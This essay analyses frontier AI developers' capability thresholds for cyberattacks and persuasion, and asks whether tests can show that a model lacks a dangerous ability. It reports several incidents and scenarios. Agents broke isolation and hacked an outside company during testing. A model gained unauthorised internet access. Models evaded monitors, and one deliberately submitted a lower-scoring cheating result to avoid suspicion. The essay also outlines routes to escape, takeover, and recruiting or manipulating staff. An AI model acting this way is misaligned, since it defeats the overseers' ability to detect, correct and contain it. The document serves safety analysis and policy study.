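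Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers misalignment, automated research, and biological and chemical weapons, but does not treat cyberattacks as a core danger. According to Mowshowitz, the reason is that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own. He understands the argument but finds the omission odd, and thinks Anthropic has to deal with cyber in practice.

For takeover, the objection is strong. On a route such as escape, hacking is one of several prerequisites, so the damage it could do alone is the wrong measure of its importance. Anthropic considers escape in its misalignment assessment, so it doesn't ignore cyber ability altogether. But without a threshold, no particular level of hacking skill obliges the company to reconsider its argument. Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice trouble in time. He cites an evaluation in which its models had unintended internet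 access 141,006 times, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to go back and check.

### Helping an attacker and acting alone

Most of these thresholds measure how much a model helps human attackers. The template and DeepMind's level do so explicitly. OpenAI's High level describes what a model can automate, but the main danger OpenAI associates with it is more attacks of existing kinds. OpenAI's Critical level comes closest to measuring what a model could do for itself, because it requires the model to work without human help.

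Help to attackers, or uplift, is a difference:

uplift = performance with the model − performance without it

A route to takeover instead requires the model itself to reach some level of ability. A model that scores 6 out of 10 for cyber ability might add nothing to the work of a hacker who scores 8, yet be good enough to break into a badly defended system. The template largely avoids this problem by starting with non-experts, whose results such a model would improve.

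Low uplift for novices in a proper test is fairly good evidence that a model cannot hack well alone, including on its own behalf. If it could break into a defended network by itself, a novice would only have to ask, and the novice's results would improve sharply. High uplift is harder to interpret, because the person may be choosing the target, noticing when the model goes wrong and paying for the computers, and the model may be unable to carry out the attack without them.

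The inference from low uplift also depends on the target. The template's question is about national infrastructure and DeepMind's is about severe harm, but a model trying to escape needs only a weakness in its own developer's systems, where it already runs and has some access. It may be able to escape while well below a threshold set with power grids in mind.

Even a model that reached the Critical level would need more than hacking skill to keep running outside its developer's control. It would also need the ability to replicate and what OpenAI calls long-range autonomy. Both are research categories, for which OpenAI sets no levels. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without direction, such as a complete cyberattack, and includes deceiving people where the plan requires it. The model would also need enough stealth to avoid being shut down before it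 had set up a copy elsewhere. A cyber threshold doesn't measure these other abilities, so a model above it may still be unable to complete the escape route.

OpenAI nonetheless uses the cyber threshold to decide when it needs safeguards against a misaligned model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, expresses moderate worry about the thresholds, especially the one for cyber. It notes that cyber is the only category that triggers those safeguards. If OpenAI has set the High level above what a model needs to escape a research environment, it will apply the safeguards too late.

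### From High to Critical

On 10 December 2025, OpenAI warned that its coming models would probably reach the High level, as reported in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* promised an advisory council that would include experienced cyber defenders, and said that people might become able to misuse any developer's most advanced models for cyberattacks. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High.

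Within months, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the next threshold, Critical. The company announced this on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Staff had come to this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. A developer who can't rule out a capability can't build a safety case on its absence, so the inability argument no longer worked for the Critical level.

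OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known weaknesses. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious weaknesses in V8, which is widely used browser software. These weaknesses had become public only between June and August. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported weaknesses. In expert-led tests, it also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

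Other results from September are more mixed. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives Astra's score on ExploitGym, another test of exploit-building, as 42.4%. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the average success rate on the company's test of longer attack scenarios rose from 27% to 59%. Irregular also set the model goals on real software and hardware, without planting any weaknesses for it to find. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at the easy, medium and hard levels, but most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any at the top level, Elite.

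These results don't contradict OpenAI's decision. The Critical level requires success against "many" well-defended systems, but OpenAI doesn't define "many", so a model can arguably meet it while failing most of Irregular's harder challenges. OpenAI seems to have chosen the cautious interpretation, since its main published examples are one browser and one operating system. A developer could still use Irregular's results to argue that Astra can't reliably break into the best-defended systems, but that claim is much narrower than the claim that Astra can't escape.

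### Agents that broke out of a test

By the time of these announcements, OpenAI's models had already hacked another company, Hugging Face, without anyone telling them to. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July 2026 (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the agents got past controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. The company was testing the models' cyber abilities at the time and had reduced their safeguards to measure those abilities fully.

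Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not rated any earlier model as Critical, its highest cyber threshold. The models involved were still able to leave a test environment and enter an outside company's systems. This is direct evidence that a model can get out without reaching the Critical level. It is weaker evidence about takeover, because the agents would still have had to copy themselves, pay for computers and survive attempts to shut them down.

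The incident also shows a problem with inability arguments in general. A developer has to remove a model's safeguards to find out the most it can do. This is harmless with a weak model, but if the model is near the threshold, the test may be the riskiest thing the developer does with it. OpenAI says, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident, but not all of those safeguards were in place during the evaluation.

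OpenAI said on 18 August that it had responded to the incident with a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Before the incident, its monitoring had not covered all training and testing in which models used tools. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tool-using tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. Staff were expected to stop the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false.

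### Did the Critical threshold stop anything?

Under OpenAI's framework, the company must halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as a slowdown. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, declared four days later that Astra met the Critical threshold, and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

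In OpenAI's favour, it acted more than three weeks before it was sure, and delayed parts of Astra's development and release. The framework also allows work to resume once safeguards are adequate. But OpenAI decided for itself what was adequate, and made the formal finding only after concluding that its safeguards were good enough for release. The threshold changed how OpenAI developed the model but did not completely stop development.

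Safeguards and evidence about propensity together replaced the inability argument. OpenAI now says Astra could cause severe cyber harm either through misuse by malicious people or by taking unauthorised actions itself. To address misuse, OpenAI limited access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. It also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in a test of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

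OpenAI built a test for unauthorised actions based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very hard or impossible tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but it is evidence of how Astra tends to behave in one kind of situation, and OpenAI designed the test after learning what had gone wrong.

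The monitoring also has a known weakness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI saw this mostly in tests that deliberately pushed the model to hide. The finding matters for the escape route because stealth is one of the prerequisites that a cyber threshold leaves out.

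### The promised new framework

News reports described OpenAI's plans for its framework more dramatically than the company did. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called it a rewrite, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) said OpenAI considered the old version obsolete for models that can hack autonomously. OpenAI itself said it would "evolve" the framework and needed a broader approach that built on the existing one. The new version is supposed to combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and release.

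At the end of September, after a further pause in training, OpenAI was still working on its new rules. On 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk* again described the company's approach, from isolating models during research to monitoring them after release. But OpenAI does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework by early December. The April 2025 thresholds therefore still apply, and they have no cyber level above Critical to distinguish GPT-6 Astra from a far more capable successor.

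## Why do frameworks disagree about persuasion?

Developers agree on what it means to break into a computer system, but not on how much persuasion is dangerous or whether their frameworks should cover it. OpenAI dropped its persuasion threshold in April 2025. Google DeepMind added one five months later and still calls it exploratory. Anthropic's table of thresholds doesn't include one for persuasion.

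Frameworks disagree partly because they define terms differently. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence meant to change what a person believes or does, and manipulation as persuasion that gets around a person's ability to reason, for instance by misrepresenting facts. It treats coercion as separate, whereas *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* counts bribery and blackmail as manipulation. The broader definition of manipulation suits takeover better, because a model that needs an employee's help doesn't need the employee to agree with it.

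### OpenAI's four levels

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, autonomy and weapons of mass destruction. It defined the risk levels for persuasion by the quality of human persuasion a model could match at almost no cost.

| Level | How persuasive the model's output is | Why OpenAI drew the line there |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little effect |
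| Medium | Like an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with a typical stranger | It would be like hiring a huge, cheap and moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Enough to make almost anyone act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | It could be a weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

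OpenAI said it would release a model only if its risk was Medium or below with safeguards in place. Tests of deception and of social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information) counted towards the persuasion level.

The Critical level is close to what some routes to takeover would require, but the gap between Medium and High is very wide. A model in that gap could be far more persuasive than a newspaper column, and very good at recruiting accomplices, without being able to swing a national election.

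In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and did not keep it as a research category. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions at the level of society. It would instead rely on its Model Spec (the document that sets out how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The framework kept social engineering only as part of long-range autonomy, for which OpenAI sets no levels.

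OpenAI did not specify which of its five criteria persuasion fails. It could be measurability, or the requirement that harm be immediate or inevitable, since public opinion usually changes slowly and can change back. The second explanation fits propaganda but not the old Critical level, because an employee persuaded to hand over a secret can't take it back.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that experts disagreed about the update. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said it ignored the danger to children and to people in authoritarian states. But an anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI found it reasonable. He considered persuasion hard to test before release, and a vaguer danger than help with a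 weapon or a cyberattack.

### DeepMind's exploratory level

Flynn and colleagues announced Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, and the company kept the wording in April 2026. A model reaches "Harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory)" if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" by interacting with people, and if that change is reasonably likely to add expected harm on a severe scale.

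The definition does not specify how large a change must be to count as substantial, or which contexts count. Google DeepMind calls the research nascent and warns that the level may change considerably. It recommends only moderately strong security for a model that reaches the level, because the harm would arrive more slowly than in its other scenarios and society could defend itself.

DeepMind classes manipulation as a misuse risk, as it does cyber, so a model that reaches its manipulation level needs no extra safeguards for internal use. Only the level for stealth and situational awareness is left to cover a misaligned model that manipulates the company's own staff, and that level's definition does not mention persuasion.

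Anthropic, by contrast, considers persuasion as part of a route to takeover but sets no threshold for it. Its early sabotage reports covered the risk of a model distorting decisions in major governments, but Anthropic argued mainly that the model lacked the propensity to do so. It did not argue that Claude was too unpersuasive to influence an official.

### The law brings the subject back

European law has made it harder for companies to leave persuasion out of their frameworks. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that make the most advanced models, and they can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow the Code must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have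 signed the Code. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, a newsletter article, reports that xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and that Meta had not signed.

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company must analyse each risk it has identified and decide whether that risk is acceptable before putting a model on the EU market. It must also explain the criteria it used.

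OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how it meets the Code and a Californian law. The framework covers harmful manipulation but commits the company to measure almost nothing about it. OpenAI estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from the other three risks and describes three tiers of capability for them, but says it is still in the early stages of developing an approach to manipulation. The framework mentions a risk tier for manipulation but doesn't describe it, so no test result could show that a model had reached it. OpenAI thinks monitoring models after release may be a better defence against manipulation than testing them beforehand.

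OpenAI's definition is also mostly about the public. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. If a model blackmailed an employee, that would probably come under loss of control instead, because that category includes conduct that would be extortion if a person did it. Patiently winning an employee's trust doesn't clearly fit either category.

The Code may leave room for this approach. It calls for forecasts of future capability only for risks where a company has defined tiers, which suggests that some risks may have no tiers. But regulators seem to want monitoring as well as testing. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the Commission's AI Office discussed in July 2026 how evidence from real-world use could complement pre-release tests.

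### Three uses of persuasion

A model trying to take over could use persuasion to move mass opinion, win over a few powerful people, or recruit helpers, and each use requires something different.

| Use | What success depends on | What a good test would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Moving mass opinion | The average effect, how long it lasts and how many people the model reaches | Changes of opinion in a large random sample, with a later follow-up |
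| Winning over a few powerful people | The effect on particular, well-advised people, perhaps over months | Decisions by experienced people after long contact with the model |
| Recruiting helpers | The most willing person among many, and how soon somebody reports the model | Rare cases in which someone takes a costly or forbidden action |

The number of people a model talks to limits how far it can shift mass opinion. If it changes the minds of one in 20 voters it talks to, and has to shift 2% of the electorate, it must talk to 40% of all voters. A model that few people use can't do this, however well it argues.

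For recruitment, a tiny success rate may be enough. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* suggests, as an example of a pass level, that evaluators should be 99% confident that a model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each test task. A 0.1% chance of winning over one particular minister is small. But if a model approaches 1,000 people and has a 0.1% chance with each, its chance of recruiting at least one is

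1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 63%

People whom the model fails to recruit may report it. Suppose each approach has a 0.1% chance of recruiting a helper and a 1% chance of ending in a report, and the model continues until one of these happens. By the formula that Clymer and colleagues gave for repeated attempts, its chance of finding a helper first is 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 9%. How persuasive a model must be to recruit someone therefore depends on how many people it can contact and how readily they report it.

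No single threshold can cover all three uses. If a developer sets it at the ability to swing an election, the warning will come much too late for a model that needs only one accomplice. Every current model has probably crossed a threshold as low as occasionally persuading someone.

Influence inside an AI company can also build up slowly. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* describes a model that earns its colleagues' trust through useful work and gradually makes a whole team more relaxed about safety rules. METR raised a similar worry in its first review of Anthropic.

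### What the experiments found

Most of the evidence concerns mass opinion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

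Participants moved an average of 9.4 points further towards the model's position than people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

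The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. But in the most persuasive setups, 29.7% of the models' factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

Two of the findings make it harder to set a threshold. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points of persuasion. But two versions of GPT-4o of roughly the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. A developer who uses computing power to decide when to retest could miss a jump like that. The researchers also had a second model choose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn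 from a small model that anyone can download. The small model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which matched or exceeded that of the older version of GPT-4o. So testing a model only as its developer released it may understate how persuasive other people can make it.

DeepMind's studies measured actions as well as opinions. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine of them with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, finance and health. About a third of the participants read one-sided information cards. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of pushing them in one direction. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques, and in the other they told it not to deceive anyone. Participants then had a chance to act, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a small bonus.

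The results varied a great deal by subject:

- **Public policy:** both versions of the model changed more beliefs and won more petition signatures than the cards did, but they did not significantly increase donations.
- **Finance:** both versions changed more beliefs, and more participants staked bonus money on the investment plan they had made.
- **Health:** the model had the least effect. The version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's beliefs less often than the cards did.

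Results from India also differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Akbulut and colleagues concluded that test results in one subject or country are a poor guide to results in another.

In the policy conversations, the researchers also found manipulative techniques in 30.3% of the model's responses when they had asked for them and in 8.8% when they had not. Yet the more manipulative version was usually no better at changing beliefs or behaviour, and appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less success. A developer therefore can't estimate how persuasive a model is by counting its manipulative messages, and has to test it on people.

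There is also evidence that models can be more persuasive than people. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* cites an experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than human persuaders at steering quiz-takers towards both right and wrong answers, even though the humans earned money for success. On OpenAI's old scale, these results suggest that models had reached at least Medium by 2025, but they give little idea of how far any model is from High.

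### From survey answers to takeover

Survey experiments work fairly well as proxy tasks for influencing mass opinion. If a model can't persuade someone who is paid to talk to it for nine minutes, it is unlikely to persuade a voter who has less reason to engage. But models do persuade people in these experiments, so developers can't use the results to rule out mass persuasion as a route to takeover.

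These results don't show that a model could swing a national election either. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through long, fact-filled political discussions outside a survey. Their participants heard only the model's side during the conversation, whereas in an election opponents would respond, perhaps with their own AI models. An average shift of 9.4 points in agreement also doesn't mean that 9.4% of votes would change.

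For the other two uses, even a very low score would prove little. A short chat with a stranger doesn't show the most a model could achieve over months with an official who has come to depend on it. An average can also hide the few people who would do almost anything the model asked. And recruitment may not require changing anyone's mind, since a model with money could pay people to help.

A high score is weak evidence that a model is dangerous, because signing a petition is a much smaller step than betraying an employer. Participants in DeepMind's studies had only a few dollars at stake. When *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* appeared in July 2025, nobody had tested whether a model could manipulate people into disabling oversight or handing over sensitive data.

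Such a test would have to be artificial, because researchers can't ethically cause real harm to find out whether a model is able to. It would also be expensive. To be 99% confident that a model's success rate is below 0.1%, evaluators would need about 4,600 attempts without a single success:

0.999<sup>4603</sup> ≈ 0.01

That is nearly half the number of people who took part in all nine of DeepMind's studies, and it covers only one task. The calculation also assumes that the participants are as easy to persuade as the people a model would approach in practice, and that the model performs as well as it can. The second assumption is especially uncertain here, because a model that hides its abilities from evaluators is already manipulating them.

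### Is a poor threshold better than none?

OpenAI has a reasonable argument for leaving persuasion out of its framework. The measured effect of persuasion changes with the subject, the country and the details of training, so any number would be somewhat arbitrary. Persuasion also has good uses. Goldman and Kahn mention research in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories, and a company can hardly remove a model's ability to argue from evidence. The company may also learn more about propaganda by watching for real campaigns than by running surveys.

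That argument is strongest for campaigns to sway mass opinion, which are easier to spot because they have to reach many people. It is weakest for a model that influences its developer's own staff, which can happen before release, when there are no public users to monitor. The model may also need to succeed only once, so a company that waits for evidence of harm may get it too late.

Even a rough threshold gives a company a reason to run tests. DeepMind used the methods from its human studies to assess Gemini 3 Pro under its framework. It also found in those studies that some obvious shortcuts, such as counting manipulative messages, don't work. OpenAI's framework gives the company no comparable reason to pay for such studies. But a threshold could do harm if a developer treated a low score in a political survey as proof that its model couldn't recruit anyone.

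A developer without a good test of persuasion can still write a safety case, but it can't rule out any route by arguing that the model is too weak at persuasion. In the invented example with three routes, weak persuasion was the only thing that stopped the model from steering officials' decisions. A developer without such a test would have to assume the model could complete that route, and argue that safeguards would stop the model or that it would not try.

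## Can tests still show that a model lacks a capability?

The usual evidence that a model lacks a prerequisite is that it failed a test. But a model can fail a test of something it is able to do, and this has become more likely as models have improved.

### What a failed test is worth

A model may fail a test of a capability it has because evaluators haven't found the prompts, tools or training that bring out its best work. It may also have deliberately underperformed (sandbagged), which is easier if it recognises the test. Even a correct result can be out of date six months later if somebody has built better tools around the same model.

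Suppose evaluators think, before a test, that there is a probability p that the model has a dangerous capability. If it lacks the capability, it will fail. If it has the capability, there is still a probability e that it fails, through poor elicitation or sandbagging. After a failure, the probability that it has the capability is

P(has it | failed) = pe / (pe + 1 − p)

The numbers in this table are invented.

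| Model | p, before the test | e, chance of failing anyway | Chance that it has the capability, after failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Moderately capable | 20% | 10% | 2.4% |
| Strong | 50% | 10% | 9.1% |
| Strong, and good at recognising tests | 50% | 40% | 29% |

The test and the result are the same in every row, but the failure nearly rules out danger for the weak model and leaves a 29% chance of it for the last one. Repeating the test would not help much, because whatever hid the capability the first time would probably hide it again.

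### Lower bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish the least a model can do but not the most, because a model that fails a task might succeed with more training or better scaffolding. Evaluators have no principled way to tell when they have reached the model's limit.

CyberSecEval 2 tests whether models can find and exploit software weaknesses. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the test's buffer overflows, a common kind of programming error. When a project called Naptime gave the same model better scaffolding, it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. A safety case based on the original score would have needed a margin large enough to cover a twentyfold rise.

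The problem is worse for takeover than for misuse. To assess misuse, evaluators only have to get as much out of the model as an attacker could, and they may have advantages over the attacker, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. In a takeover, the model acts for itself, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that it might use abilities that no evaluator has discovered. A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might also learn what it lacks from information it comes across while working.

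They conclude that a failed test is not, by itself, strong evidence of inability. That seems too sweeping for weak models, but about right for a model that evaluators already expect to be capable. The Naptime result also dates from 2024, when models depended heavily on scaffolding. Barnett and Thiergart thought that later models, trained to work as agents, might need less of it, though they were very unsure. If so, evaluators may now be less likely to miss an ability because the model lacked good tools.

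METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that developers' policies share an intention to test models in a way that does not underestimate their capabilities. The best replies to Barnett and Thiergart address how a developer could know that its tests had achieved this.

### Training the model on the task

Fine-tuning a model on the dangerous task, or on a proxy for it, pushes it towards doing well whatever its goals are, which lowers e in the formula. A model that still fails has either resisted the training or lacks the ability.

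Barnett and Thiergart accept that this method may work where people can supply examples, as they can for known software weaknesses. But nobody can supply examples of an attack that no person has thought of, so the method is least useful for superhuman abilities.

Developers also don't always fine-tune models for these tests. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it did no fine-tuning for most of its tests of covert ability. It searched for better prompts for SHADE-Arena, its test of secret side tasks, and tried a version of the model trained to refuse fewer harmful requests. Neither improved the results significantly. Reluctance to do harm therefore probably doesn't explain the low scores, but the model could still have hidden its ability for some other reason.

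Anthropic didn't go further because it expected the obvious kind of training to make the model unrealistically good at the test. A developer may therefore have to choose between a score that could be too low and one that is probably too high. The second is more useful for an inability argument, because a model that fails even after such training very probably can't do the task. But the developer would be deliberately making a model harder to catch.

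### Continuity with earlier models

If each generation of models scores a little better than the last, a sudden hidden leap in capability is less likely. Anthropic used this argument against the possibility that Mythos Preview was sandbagging. Scores on its tests of secret side tasks had risen at a plausible rate from one generation to the next. To fit that trend while hiding its ability, Mythos Preview would have had to work out what score would look natural and then achieve it, apparently without writing any of this reasoning down.

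However, Mythos Preview did worse than Claude Opus 4.6, an older and generally weaker model, on two other tests of covert ability. This surprised Anthropic. The company still thought the model was unlikely to have underperformed deliberately, partly because staff had read many of the transcripts from one of the tests, but it was less confident of this than it had been for earlier models.

Continuity can also support a claim about propensity. People had used earlier Claude models heavily, and Anthropic would have expected to see warning signs if any of them had consistently pursued dangerous goals. A successor trained in much the same way is therefore less likely to have such goals. This argument is weakest after a large jump in capability, when a developer most needs reassurance. Anthropic gave it less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump was larger than between previous releases.

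Barnett and Thiergart also object that a single change in training could produce a dangerous ability and its milder precursor at the same time. Developers hope to see the precursor first, but in that case it would give them no warning.

### Experience in real use

Anthropic treats records of its own staff using a model for real work as its main protection against test awareness, because in real work there is no test for the model to recognise. It concedes that ordinary work is less varied and less hostile than a deliberate test, so behaviour that appears only in extreme situations may not show up. A very careful model might also avoid doing anything noticeable for months. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that Opus 4.6 or any weaker model could have kept this up without some earlier slip.

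Mythos Preview shows both the value of this evidence and the risk of gathering it. Anthropic saw the most worrying behaviour in early versions, such as taking reckless measures to finish a difficult task, when staff used the model for complex work, not in the company's tests. Anthropic admitted that it had not known how much risk the model posed when it first let staff use it, so finding this behaviour meant taking a risk that the tests were supposed to rule out.

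Relying on experience after release is tolerable if early mistakes are small, but it is a poor basis for a claim about takeover, since a model inside its developer's systems already has much of the access it would need. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) warns that risks now emerge while developers are still building a model. Experience after release comes too late to rule those out. Real use is also better evidence about what a model tends to do than about what it could do, because users rarely ask for anything close to the dangerous task.

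### Tests that models recognise and tests that they pass

Anthropic thought Mythos Preview could probably recognize the tests of its covert abilities as tests. To see how much this recognition affected the model's behavior, staff repeated some of the alignment tests while suppressing the internal activity associated with recognizing a test. The model misbehaved modestly more in some ways, particularly by cooperating with harmful instructions, but the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited.

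This is fairly reassuring about the model's behaviour. But Anthropic had no direct evidence that the technique would expose a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test, and it did not use the technique in its most realistic tests. The experiment measured behaviour, so it reveals little about whether the model was hiding a capability.

In one transcript from a test of AI research skills, Mythos Preview had several solutions with unfairly high scores and deliberately submitted one of the lower-scoring ones to look less suspicious. This was a single case, and the model was hiding a kind of cheating, not a dangerous skill, but it still adjusted its score according to how the score would look, which sandbagging requires. By July 2026, Anthropic warned in its policy that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing", and gave this as one reason it could not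 guarantee a strong argument against sabotage.

A simpler difficulty is that models have begun to pass the tests, and a test can support an inability argument only while models fail it. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how quickly models stopped failing two tests that developers used to judge whether a model could help make a biological weapon. Models matched human experts on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, within a year of its release in 2023. Lab-Bench came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its section about correcting errors in laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts.

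The same thing happened to harder tests in 2026. By February, most of Anthropic's automated tests of long tasks had become too easy to rule out any capabilities, and in September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. After a perfect score, the developer needs a harder test or another kind of evidence. The score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because the test may be much easier than the real task.

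For AI research, Anthropic relied on the judgement of its own staff, through the survey of 16 people that METR criticised, and later on estimates of how fast the whole company was progressing. A survey is harder for a model to mislead than a test, because the model would have to underperform through weeks of everyday work, with no obvious sign that anyone is measuring it. But employees see only what the model does with the tools they have given it. A 2024 survey of people using GPT-4 Turbo without Naptime's scaffolding would presumably have missed what the model could do with it. Expert judgement therefore reduces the worry about sandbagging more than the worry about elicitation.

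### Did inability arguments fail within a year?

In early 2025 Buck Shlegeris, who works on controlling untrusted AI at the safety research organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". He meant that by about the beginning of 2026 models would be able to do dangerous things, so developers could no longer call a model safe on the grounds that it lacked the ability.

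| Domain | Around the deadline | Later in 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic was relying on safeguards | Its policy promised to keep them at least as strong | Right |
| Cyber | OpenAI treated a model as High in February | It could not rule out Critical in August | Right for High, too early for Critical |
| AI research | Anthropic still ruled out its lower threshold, mainly with a staff survey | It declared in November that it had met its current threshold | Too early, though the argument was already weak |
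| Sabotage and escape | Capability limits mostly supported other arguments | Anthropic kept only the limits on covertness and reliability in April | Nearly right |
| Persuasion | Developers had no good test for the uses that matter most for takeover | The same | Impossible to judge |

The prediction was most accurate about weapons. In May 2025, only a few months after Shlegeris spoke, Anthropic activated stronger safeguards with Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training make such a weapon.

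An inability argument can fail because a model gains the ability, or because the developer can no longer show that it hasn't. Shlegeris expected models to gain the abilities. In biology and AI research, developers lost confidence in their evidence that models lacked dangerous capabilities before anyone had shown that a model had them. In either case, the safety case can no longer rely on inability, because the developer bears the burden of proof.

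The prediction was somewhat too pessimistic about takeover as a whole, because METR's finding that agents in early 2026 could not sustain a large rogue deployment is still partly an inability claim. The strict version of the inability claim, which assumes that nobody stops the model, did fail.

### What developers add

In early 2025, Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that the change was from claiming that an AI cannot do dangerous things to claiming that it cannot do them while people watch it very closely. He thought developers were "not at all" ready to make the new claim.

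In its policy, Anthropic allows for the same change, since it expects a safety case against sabotage to rely less on capability limits as the risk grows. OpenAI made the change under more pressure, strengthening its isolation and monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, added that OpenAI had monitored everything Astra did, including its written reasoning, and had required it to pass alignment tests before more staff could use it.

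On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training gained limited access to the internet. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff took another two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the improvements OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

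During that pause, on 28 September, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubted that they could be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity. On 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI set out the protections it relies on at each stage of a model's life. According to 日本時事新聞, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. The company may stop training or withhold a model if the evidence falls short.

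| Stage | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|
| Research and training | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by staff | Alignment, automatic blocking of dangerous requests and actions, monitoring |
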